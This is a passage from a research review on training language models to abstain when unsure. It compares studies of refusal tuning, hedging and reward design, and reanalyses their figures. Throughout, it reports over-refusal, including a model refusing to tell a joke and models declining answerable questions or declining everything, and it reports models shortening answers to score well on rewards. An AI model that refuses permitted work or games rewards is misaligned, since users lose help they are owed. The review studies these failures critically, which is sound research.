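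On word problems, Xu and colleagues got better results than RLKF by sampling several full solutions to each problem and giving an answer only if enough of them agreed. This method answered 20.1% of GSM8K problems correctly and 22.9% wrongly, compared with 17.0% and 40.4% for RLKF. On sums, it gave more right answers than RLKF but also more wrong ones, so neither was clearly better. This pattern would be expected if the difficulty of a sum is apparent at a glance and that of a word problem is not, but the agreement method also had several attempts at each problem and used about ten times the computation.

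## Long-form writing

A biography makes dozens of separate claims, and the model may know only some of them, while even a multi-step word problem has one final answer, which the model can give or withhold. When a user asks for the life of a minor politician, the model can decline the request, leave out the details it is unsure of, express doubt about them, or state everything as fact. Refusal-aware tuning on short questions teaches the model to choose only between declining and stating everything as fact.

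Suppose a biography would contain twenty claims, ten with a 95% chance of being true and ten with a 30% chance. A true claim earns one point and a false one loses three. Writing all twenty claims would score 12.5 − 22.5 = −10 points on average, and declining would score 0. A model that can only write all twenty or decline should therefore decline, and the user loses the ten claims that were likely to be true. A model that could leave out only the ten doubtful claims would score 9.5 − 1.5 = 8 on average.

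### Scoring one claim at a time

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of long answers with a version of FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, such as a person's place of birth. A search program retrieves passages about each claim from Wikipedia or the web, and a language model checks whether the passages support the claim. A text's score is the share of its claims that the passages support, and the tested model's score is the average over its texts.

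This share doesn't measure how much a text contains. A biography that gives only the person's nationality can score 100%. A refusal contains no claims, so its share is 0/0 and researchers have to choose a value. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) count it as fully supported in *Stick to What You Know*, so a model that declines every request gets a perfect score, as it would on a set of unanswerable questions.

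The automatic checker can also score vague text too highly. Becker and colleagues note that it accepts generic claims, for example that a singer has released several albums, even when the biography describes a person who doesn't exist.

### From short questions to biographies

Researchers could test whether abstention carries over to long answers by training a model to abstain on short questions alone and then asking it for biographies or explanations. Five studies come close, but none is a clean test.

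In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied refusal-aware tuning to Llama 2 7B, using questions from TriviaQA. The tuned model declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The refusal rate of a control model, trained with the same number of refusals attached to random questions, did not vary with familiarity. However, all the test questions also came from TriviaQA.

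Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't easily fit the individual answers to questions about things it has not stored, so it learns one reply that minimises the average training error over all of them, and later gives that reply whenever a question is unfamiliar. If that reply is "I don't know", a request for a biography of an obscure person might produce nothing else, while a request about a famous person would produce an ordinary biography, including errors. Most people are somewhere between obscure and famous, and Kang and colleagues say that their explanation does not yet cover partly familiar questions. It also assumes that the new request resembles the training questions in style, which a request for a biography does not.

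For long answers, the researchers stopped using refusal labels. The ideal target would include only the details familiar to the model, but they note that such targets can be expensive to collect. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train separate models on biographies and on plots of books and films, with a reward of 2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Under this scheme, including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, and the model can apply this threshold to each claim separately.

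Checking every training reply with FActScore would have been too slow, so a separate reward model predicted the rewards. A reward model has gaps in its knowledge, and if it gives high rewards to claims it can't check, it will train the writing model to make up facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained the reward model on replies sampled from Llama 2 itself. Where Llama 2 lacks the facts, its replies are mostly wrong and get low rewards, so the reward model learns to give low rewards to unfamiliar material.

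Training with this reward model raised the average share of true facts from 47% under ordinary fine-tuning to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plots, without reducing the number of true facts. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still partly wrong but much closer. This is the behaviour wanted in long-form writing, but it came from training on long answers, so it provides no evidence of transfer from short ones.

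### Stating doubt inside the answer

A model can also mention a doubtful detail and say that it is unsure about it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models to do this in biographies and other descriptive answers in *LoGU*. They split each model's own answers into claims, checked the claims, and rewrote some of the false ones as admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when she was born". They fine-tuned the models on these answers, then used preference training to favor answers that hedge false claims over answers that hedge true ones. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

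| Test | True, before | True, after | False, before | False, after | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 | 12.3 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact (38 topics) | 28.4 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHalu (entities from user chats) | 20.8 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model dropped about four false claims for every true one. On LongFact, it dropped more true claims (6.6) than false ones (2.5). Losing almost a quarter of the true claims on LongFact is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the training preserves the amount of information.

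They also turned each hedged detail into a short question and asked the model directly. The model got 81% of the hedged details wrong on biographies but only 55% on LongFact. Many of the LongFact hedges therefore concerned facts the model could supply when asked, which is collateral over-refusal at the level of a single claim. (Some of the other details may have failed only because they were too vague to count.) The model hedged too often for a test as easy as LongFact, but it still chose which claims to hedge much better than chance. About 14% of the original claims on LongFact were false, compared with about 61% in biographies, and hedging at random would have scored roughly the same percentages. The lower score on LongFact therefore doesn't mean that the model discriminated worse there.

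Human readers found the answers most helpful when 20% of the claims in the training data were hedged. At 60%, the answers became less helpful and less fluent, so a threshold that works for a single question can make longer writing tiresome to read.

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) left the answer unchanged and added a list of its doubtful claims at the end. Their method, UNIT, estimates the base model's uncertainty about each claim in a training answer from the probabilities of alternative wordings that agree with the claim or contradict it. UNIT lists the most uncertain quarter of all claims, but if one answer has more than ten of them, it replaces that answer's list with a warning about the whole answer.

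The trained Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce the lists, but they did little to help readers. Wu and colleagues scored the lists by averaging the share of false claims the model listed and the share of true claims it left off. A random list would score 50%, and the model scored between 50% and 55%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty measure itself would have scored only about 62%, so most of the weakness comes from the measure.

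Deleting the uncertain claims from the training answers made biographies more truthful, but a judging model rated them less helpful. The judge was told to ignore correctness, so invented details counted in an answer's favour, and the loss of helpfulness to a real reader may be smaller than measured.

### Rewriting answers to fit the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues went further and probed what the base model could recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, prepares training data from OASST1, a collection of volunteers' conversations with an assistant. They used the first request and reply from each of 3,468 conversations. The requests are general instructions, including requests for code, jokes and explanations, so this study doesn't test abstention trained on short questions either.

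The method splits each reply into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the user's words. For each remaining claim, a stronger model writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information" if it judges that too little is left.

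This rule is milder than requiring ten correct replies out of ten. Suppose each answer independently confirms a claim with probability p and otherwise contradicts it. The claim then counts as known if both answers confirm it for at least three of the five questions, which has a one-half chance of happening when p² = 0.5, or p ≈ 0.71. That corresponds to a penalty λ of about 2.4 for a false claim.

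One of the original replies states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked ten times, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered 27% each time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten reply therefore omits the 85% figure. The claim was true, but training on it would have taught the model to state a fact it could not recall. With this base model, the method removed 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 replies into refusals.

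Becker and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it separately on the original data and on a version with claims deleted according to UNIT's uncertainty measure. They asked each model to write 500 biographies and describe 500 entities from WildHalu. The counts of false claims in the table are calculated from the number of true claims and the share of all claims that were true.

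| Test | Training data | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | True share | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Biographies | UNIT deletion | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 76.6% | 74.4 |
| WildHalu | UNIT deletion | 0 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 81.2% | 79.4 |
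| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 84.2% | 84.1 |

The FActScore of 76.4 for biographies owes much to the credit for refusals. The 252 refusals contribute 100 points each, so the 248 biographies that the model wrote must average x, where

252 × 100 + 248x = 500 × 76.4,

which gives x = 52.4. The same correction lowers the score for the original data only from 34.1 to 33.6. The gain from Recall Rewrite is therefore 42 points as reported but 19 on the biographies written.

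Even the 19 points overstate how much the writing improved, because the model avoided the harder people. On the 248 people whom both models wrote about, about 48.5% of claims were true after ordinary training and 56.3% after Recall Rewrite. So about 12 points of the 20-point rise in the share of true claims came from declining to write about some people, and 8 came from better biographies. Those biographies were also shorter, averaging 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, compared with 14.7 and 15.6 after ordinary training.

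Most of the refusals were appropriate. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people. The ordinarily trained model wrote biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer, and its biography of her contained one true claim and 21 false ones. Only one of the 248 biographies, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was at least 70% true.

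WildHalu covers more familiar subjects, and the refusals on it were less accurate. In 8 of the 55 refusals, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, the Recall Rewrite model refused to answer about Lovenox, a common drug against blood clots, while the ordinary model made 21 claims about it, all correct.

Deleting claims that the UNIT measure marked as uncertain had a milder effect, and FActScore understates its benefit. It removed almost a third of the false claims from the biographies while barely changing the number of true claims or refusals. The resulting model scores best of the three on biographies if the penalty for a false claim is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a true one. Recall Rewrite is best when this ratio is between 0.6 and 1.3, and above 1.3 declining everything is better. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite is best only between 2.7 and 5.3, which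 doesn't overlap with its range on biographies. At a ratio of 2, for example, the Recall Rewrite model writes too many biographies and too few descriptions of WildHalu entities.

### Why the model learned to decline

The refusals in the training data might simply have taught the model to decline often. To test this, Becker and colleagues fixed the number of refusals at 302 and the number of other replies at 1,777, and varied the share of knowledge-dependent claims in the other replies that were known to the base model. The trained model declined 214 of the 500 biographies when all of these claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were.

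The same 302 refusals had very different effects depending on the other answers in the training data. A likely reason is that a model can learn to link refusals to missing knowledge only if the answers it trains on stay within its knowledge. If those answers also contain facts it lacks, missing knowledge no longer distinguishes the requests to decline from the ones to answer. The number of refusals also matters. In a separate version of Recall Rewrite with 100 refusals in the training data, the model declined to write 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were true.

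The effect was smaller in the other base model tested, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised its refusals on biographies from 3 to 120 and its true share from 37.3% to 47.3%.

### Short questions, code and creative writing

Becker and colleagues also tested the Qwen models on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable short questions. Two of its three parts are FalseQA and NEC, this time with answerable questions included. The third is RefuNQ, whose unanswerable questions have some nouns replaced with invented words. The paper reports what share of refusals were for unanswerable questions, and we can use this to calculate how often each model declined answerable ones.

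| Part | Unanswerable declined, ordinary training | Unanswerable declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined, ordinary training | Answerable declined, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled the refusals on answerable questions. Some of these refusals may be appropriate, because UnknownBench doesn't check whether the model knows the answers to those questions.

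The ordinarily trained model's results hint indirectly that a readiness to decline short questions need not extend to long writing. The model declined between 12% and 24% of the answerable short questions but less than 1% of the requests for biographies, although nearly two thirds of the claims it made in the biographies were false.

In mathematics, Recall Rewrite caused no refusals. The GSM8K score fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, but every reply ended in a number and the average length hardly changed. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to chance differences between training runs, and the other models trained on versions of OASST1 scored between 78% and 84%. Son and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models lost more than 20 points after training on short factual questions. The training data for Recall Rewrite kept full-length answers to many kinds of request, which may have helped preserve the model's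 habit of writing out its working.

On HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, the score rose from 83.8% to 84.3%. However, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the model could decline often without lowering its score. Such refusals are plausible because 95 of the 302 refusals in the training data replaced replies that contained code.

IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about form, such as including a title. Here the score fell from 57.5% to 54.3%, and refusals account for the loss. The Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of the 541 requests, mostly for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Asked for a short joke about a man who works at the tax office, it replied that it had insufficient information. On the requests where its reply contained no refusal phrase, the two models scored almost the same.

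The model learned to do this from training data in which the rewriting model had replaced replies to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. In seven cases, the rewriting model did so without having removed any claims. It evidently misjudged these replies as having too little information left, although the requests needed none. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only replies to requests for information, and the same filter would probably have prevented most of the refusals to tell jokes.

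### Rewards for short and long answers together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly testing transfer from short to long answers, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B on short questions, with a small reward for declining, and on long answers. Qwen then declined about 30 of 100 requests for biographies, and MiMo about 20. Wang and colleagues attribute this caution to the training on short questions.

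The reward for long answers may explain it just as well. A reply scores 1 if a judging model finds every claim in it supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for errors of form and up to 0.2 for giving little information. The judge's instructions allow sentences without factual content, including disclaimers, so a well-formed refusal would score at least 0.8 if the training applied the formula as printed. An informative answer with twenty independent claims would score higher on average only if each claim were at least 98.9% likely to be true. A model could learn to decline biographies from this reward alone, without training on short questions. The wording of the prompt may also matter, since a related model never declined unanswerable questions once the instruction to do so was removed. Testing a version trained only on the short questions would separate these causes, but the study reports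 no such test.

The same reward favours short answers. An answer with twenty claims, each 95% likely to be true, has an expected reward of 0.36. Giving only five of those claims raises the expected reward to 0.57, even after the full deduction for sparse information. The table shows the effect on Qwen, calculated from the average number of claims per reply and the share that were true. In this version, the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

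| Test | True claims, before | True claims, after | False claims, before | False claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Facts Grounding (document supplied) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

On biographies, this version of Qwen wrote more true claims than before and lost most of the false ones. That was an exception, since MiMo and the version of Qwen trained without the summary both wrote fewer true claims. On LongFact, Qwen lost about three true claims for each false one it avoided. It did much the same on Facts Grounding, where the document in the prompt contained the information, so a lack of stored knowledge can't explain the shorter answers.

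Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep the answers informative. They first rewarded the model for matching the number of claims it had made before training. This produced longer answers, but accuracy fell to the lowest of any method they compared. They also rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the old one, but this hardly increased the number of claims.

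They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the share of claims that were supported, which improved claim-level accuracy only slightly. This reward still gives the model no reason to add a claim that is less certain than those already present. Kang and colleagues instead awarded points for each fact, so adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. That may be why the models trained by Kang and colleagues kept their true facts, although the two studies also used different models and Kang's tasks were narrower.

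## Reinforcement learning and transfer from reasoning to facts

Wang and colleagues trained abstention with rewards instead of written refusals. Other researchers have done the same with mathematics and logic puzzles. Their work makes it possible to study transfer in the opposite direction, by testing whether a model that learns to decline problems it can't solve also declines factual questions it can't answer. Some report that models refused far more factual questions after this training, but few checked whether the models still answered the questions they could.

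### How a reward sets the threshold

Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to copy fixed target replies. R-Tuning, for example, makes the model practise stating correct answers that it didn't produce itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a program scores them. *TruthRL* (2025) trains the model only on its own attempts, giving a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes both kinds of training as baselines.

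TruthRL and several later studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, and a group of eight replies contains four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. If a wrong answer scores −1, the average is (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25, and the abstentions become less probable. If a wrong answer scores −3, the average is (4 − 6)/8 = −0.25, and the abstentions become more probable.

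With c right answers, w wrong ones and a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, training favours abstention when c is less than λw, or equivalently when the success rate, c/(c + w), is below the decision rule's abstention threshold of λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL's reward sets λ to 1, so its threshold is 50%. Because the model keeps writing new replies, training stops favouring abstention on a question once the model has learned to answer it, whereas a refusal label would stay in the data.

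A developer can also keep the penalty at 1 and give abstention a reward a, which puts the threshold at (1 + a)/2. Jha and colleagues (2026) did this on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied a from −0.95 to 0.3, so the threshold ranged from 2.5% to 65%.

*TIAR* (2026) argues that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Its reward is instead 1 when every attempt at the question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. An attempt's expected score is also 0 when half succeed, so abstaining still scores higher than answering only when the success rate is below 50%. The new reward strengthens the incentive to abstain on very hard questions and to answer very easy ones.

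### Groups with no right answer

Actual training can depart from this rule on hard questions. *KARL* (2026) points out that when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training favours abstention, however small its reward. GRPO usually divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group, so in such a group the size of the penalty for a wrong answer makes no difference. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an adjusted score of 1.73, whether a wrong answer loses 0.1 points or 10.

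Suppose a wrong answer loses only 0.03 points, so that the threshold is about 3%, and the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly. It should attempt the question, but eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time. When they all fail and the other responses in the group are abstentions, training pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as it would under a severe penalty. KARL reports that such groups dominate what the model learns about abstention.

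If every reply in a group is an abstention, all the replies get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model that has begun to decline everything may therefore never recover, a failure that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines. Mohamadi and colleagues ran into this failure when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, tries to prevent the collapse by adjusting the abstention reward from batch to batch.

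### Declining after an attempt

In these experiments, the model can work on a problem before it declines. Mohamadi and colleagues used "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. On one hard puzzle, a model trained without a penalty wrote that it was stuck and then gave a wrong answer. Over repeated attempts, it was right 41% of the time and wrong 48%. A model trained with a penalty of 1 wrote that it was making no progress and then declined. It declined 70% of the time, was wrong 8%, and was right at most 22%, but its score was still better.

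The researchers sorted 44 of these abstentions by stated reason. In 59% the reason was time or effort, for example that the puzzle was taking too long, and in 23% it was that the puzzle was too hard. If these reasons reflect what triggers the refusal, transfer to factual questions is doubtful, because long, fruitless reasoning is a good sign of trouble on a logic puzzle, but a model can get a singer's birthplace wrong without any reasoning.

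### What ordinary reasoning training does to abstention

Developers usually train reasoning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model gets no reward for declining to answer. KARL found that this kind of reward raised accuracy on factual questions, including on tasks outside the training data, but eliminated abstention.

*AbstentionBench* measured the effect of reasoning training on 20 datasets covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions and missing details. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help.

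The 24% is a fall in recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Recall alone could fall because the models became worse at judging when to abstain or because they became less needlessly cautious. But the F1 score, which also accounts for unnecessary abstentions, fell as well, so the models did get worse at judging when to abstain.

This figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because both reasoning models were trained to imitate reasoning written by other models. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models with a version released after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that used reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

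The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In AbstentionBench, s1.1 solved more problems when it could reason for longer, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models still answer unsolvable ones. This suggests that training could restore some abstention without teaching the models anything new about their limits.

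Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make it abstain when it should. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from GSM8K and two science and medical tests, and stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

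### Unsolvable mathematics in the training data

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tried to restore abstention by adding unsolvable problems to reasoning training. They started from about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. In the main experiment, the altered problems, called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), replaced 10% of the training problems.

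The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or declining an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. Unlike TruthRL's reward, it scored a wrong answer to a solvable problem the same as a refusal. If q is the probability that a problem is solvable and p is the model's chance of solving a solvable one, the average reward is qp for attempting the problem and 1 − q for declining it. When the model can't tell whether a problem is solvable, q is 90%, so declining has the higher average reward only if p is below 11%. The reward therefore mainly trains the model to recognise unsolvable problems, and only slightly encourages it to decline very hard ones.

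The table compares ordinary reasoning training with the same training on the mixed data. SelfAware is the collection of factual questions introduced earlier. The last column shows average accuracy on five tests of solvable math problems.

| Model | SUM problems declined, ordinary → mixed | SelfAware questions declined, ordinary → mixed | Solvable problems right, ordinary → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
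| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

The losses in mathematics were small. Much of the loss came from one competition with only 40 problems, where the Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. On GSM8K, the models lost between 0 and 5 points. Shi and colleagues don't report how many solvable problems the models declined, so the losses could come from refusals or mistakes. Some needless refusals would not be surprising, because only 87% of the altered problems that the researchers checked by hand were valid. The rest included problems that were still solvable, and the model was rewarded for declining them.

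Accuracy on solvable problems fell more when a larger share of the training data was unsolvable. When unsolvable problems made up half of the data, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of the questions it should have declined, but its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The rise on SelfAware is the main evidence for transfer from mathematics to facts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about uncertainty and recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, as Zhang and colleagues had done with R-Tuning, so they didn't measure false refusals on answerable factual questions. The models may instead have learned to decline everything except mathematics.

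The smallest model's results support this concern. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to decline unsolvable math problems, declining 1% of the SUM problems and 4% of a second set written by people. Yet its refusals on SelfAware more than doubled. It can't have transferred a skill it didn't show on the training task, so some of the rise must have another cause, such as a general readiness to decline questions that don't ask for a calculation.

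Even if a model refused many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and none of its answerable ones, this would be weak evidence about how it handles questions whose answers it doesn't know, because it can't recognise those from their wording. Under the reward used in this study, a model would receive nothing for declining such a question.

### Abstain-R1 by domain

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured refusals on answerable questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 4,600 worked replies that a stronger model had written to AbstentionBench questions, about half of which were answerable. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on SUM mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unsolvable.

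On a solvable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and declining lost 1, so declining needlessly was worse than making a mistake. On an unsolvable problem, declining earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. Suppose a model would solve a problem half the time if it were solvable, and would correctly explain the flaw 80% of the time if it weren't. Under this reward, the model should decline only when it is at least 64% sure that the problem is unsolvable. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, the threshold would be 33%.

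The held-out test was Abstain-QA, which contains multiple-choice questions on Carnatic music (a classical tradition of southern India), academic subjects from MMLU, and facts about people and things from PopQA.

| Held-out questions | Answerable questions attempted, before → after | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 64.6% → 61.1% | 39.7% → 45.5% |
| MMLU | 95.4% → 97.4% | 15.0% → 14.6% |
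| PopQA | 91.4% → 88.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% |

Abstention transferred selectively to PopQA, a new dataset. After training, the model's refusal rate rose by 25 percentage points on unanswerable questions and only 3 on answerable ones, while its accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. On Carnatic music, refusals rose by 6 points on unanswerable questions and 4 on answerable ones. The model hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of question there, although Liang and colleagues take the result as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the trained domains. On MMLU, training made almost no difference to refusals on unanswerable questions, although the paper's discussion describes an increase.

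The PopQA result may not show transfer from mathematics to facts, because the worked replies in the first stage already covered factual questions with false premises, invented entities and unknown answers. Liang and colleagues don't report how the model did on PopQA after that stage alone, so the rewards on mathematics may have added little.

They also report results on SelfAware, again with only the unanswerable questions, where refusals rose from 82% to 91%. The untrained model's high refusal rate suggests that these questions are easy to decline when the prompt invites refusal, which is another reason to give little weight to the 94% and 99% in Shi and colleagues.

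### From short medical questions to patient cases

Mohamadi and colleagues provide better evidence on questions that have an answer the model may not know. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, which consists mostly of short recall questions (median 11 words in the test set), and tested it on MedQA, which describes patients at length (median 114 words). The prompt stated the penalty and included "I don't know" as a fifth option. Every question in both sets is answerable, so the answer rate below is also the rate on answerable items.

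| Penalty in training | MedMCQA answer rate | MedMCQA selective accuracy | MedQA answer rate | MedQA selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

Selective accuracy was nearly as high on the new questions as on the familiar kind, and always above the threshold that the penalty implies. The researchers also checked whether the models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. They took the questions each model mostly declined and checked how accurately the model trained without a penalty had answered them. For a penalty of 1, that model was right on 36% of the declined MedQA questions and, calculating from its overall accuracy, about 57% of the others. On MedMCQA, the figures were 38% and 62%. The gap was 24 points on MedMCQA and 21 on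 MedQA, so most of the ability to pick out the harder questions carried over.

The threshold for answering carried over less well. With a penalty of 1, the model attempted 76% of the MedQA questions but only 54% of those in MedMCQA, although the two sets were about equally hard for the model trained without a penalty. The model trained with the penalty refused about 16% of the questions that the no-penalty model got right on MedQA, compared with 36% on MedMCQA. So it was more willing to answer on MedQA, whereas the supervised models on ParaRel and Non-AmbigQA had become too cautious. At a penalty of 1, the model trained with it scored 10 points per 100 MedQA questions, twice as many as the model that answered everything.

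The model trained with a higher penalty, 5, answered so few MedQA questions that it scored only 0.8 points per 100, barely more than it would have scored by declining them all. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined over 99% of questions on both sets. Declining this often may be the correct policy for a model this small, because a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to answer, and none of the medical models reached that accuracy.

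Abstention was more accurate on difficult MATH problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a penalty of 1, and its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.3% while its right answers fell by less than one point. The model without a penalty solved the problems that the penalized model mostly declined 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. But the researchers trained and tested separate models for logic, mathematics and medicine, so the study can't show whether abstention learned in one domain carries over to another.

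One MATH model was also trained to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its refusal rate rose by 8 percentage points as the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A reward-trained model therefore tends to apply its training threshold to a new task, even when the prompt specifies a different one.

### Rewards compared with written refusals

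Liang and colleagues compared training with rewards to supervised tuning on the same base model. Their Abstain-Test covers mathematics and seven other domains, including medicine, fact-checking and world knowledge. Most of its questions come from the same datasets as the worked replies. The table also includes the model's accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted, calculated from the other figures.

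| Training | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Accuracy when attempting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 60% |
| Worked replies | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 67% |
| Worked replies, including SUM | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 62% |
| Rewards on SUM only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 61% |
| Worked replies, then rewards | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 72% |

The version trained only with rewards on mathematics is the most interesting for transfer. It declined unanswerable questions at a rate 56 percentage points higher than the untrained model did, and it declined fewer answerable ones, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the change. Liang and colleagues don't break this result down by domain, but mathematics would have to make up at least 56% of the unanswerable questions to account for the whole rise, so the rewards probably affected other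 domains too.

This version also refused more often where it should have, and less often where it shouldn't have, than the version trained on the smaller set of worked replies. Its advantage is less clear over the version that also had worked replies for the SUM problems. That model refused more questions of both kinds, and the difference between its two refusal rates was about the same (54 points against 53). Combining worked replies with rewards gave the most right answers, mainly because the model was more accurate when it attempted a question. So the experiment supports using rewards to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, but it doesn't establish that they make refusals more selective.

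The details of the reward mattered as much as the choice of method. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for needless refusals, the combined version declined 36% of the answerable questions instead of 20%, and its share of right answers fell to 46%. With the penalty in place, needless refusals fell in mathematics, where the model had received its rewards, but rose somewhat in world knowledge.

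Prompting alone produced some of the improvement. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones. The trained model therefore has to be compared with the original model both with and without a good prompt.

For unknown factual questions, the evidence for this comparison is less direct. TruthRL evaluated its three-way reward on four knowledge tests, with and without retrieved documents. During training, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model was not just repeating a fixed refusal phrase more often. In Cheng and colleagues, the clearest example of desired transfer also came from reinforcement learning. But RLKF, which also used rewards, led to many poorly targeted refusals on GSM8K, so reward training alone does not prevent over-refusal on a different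 kind of task.

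## What limits where refusals appear

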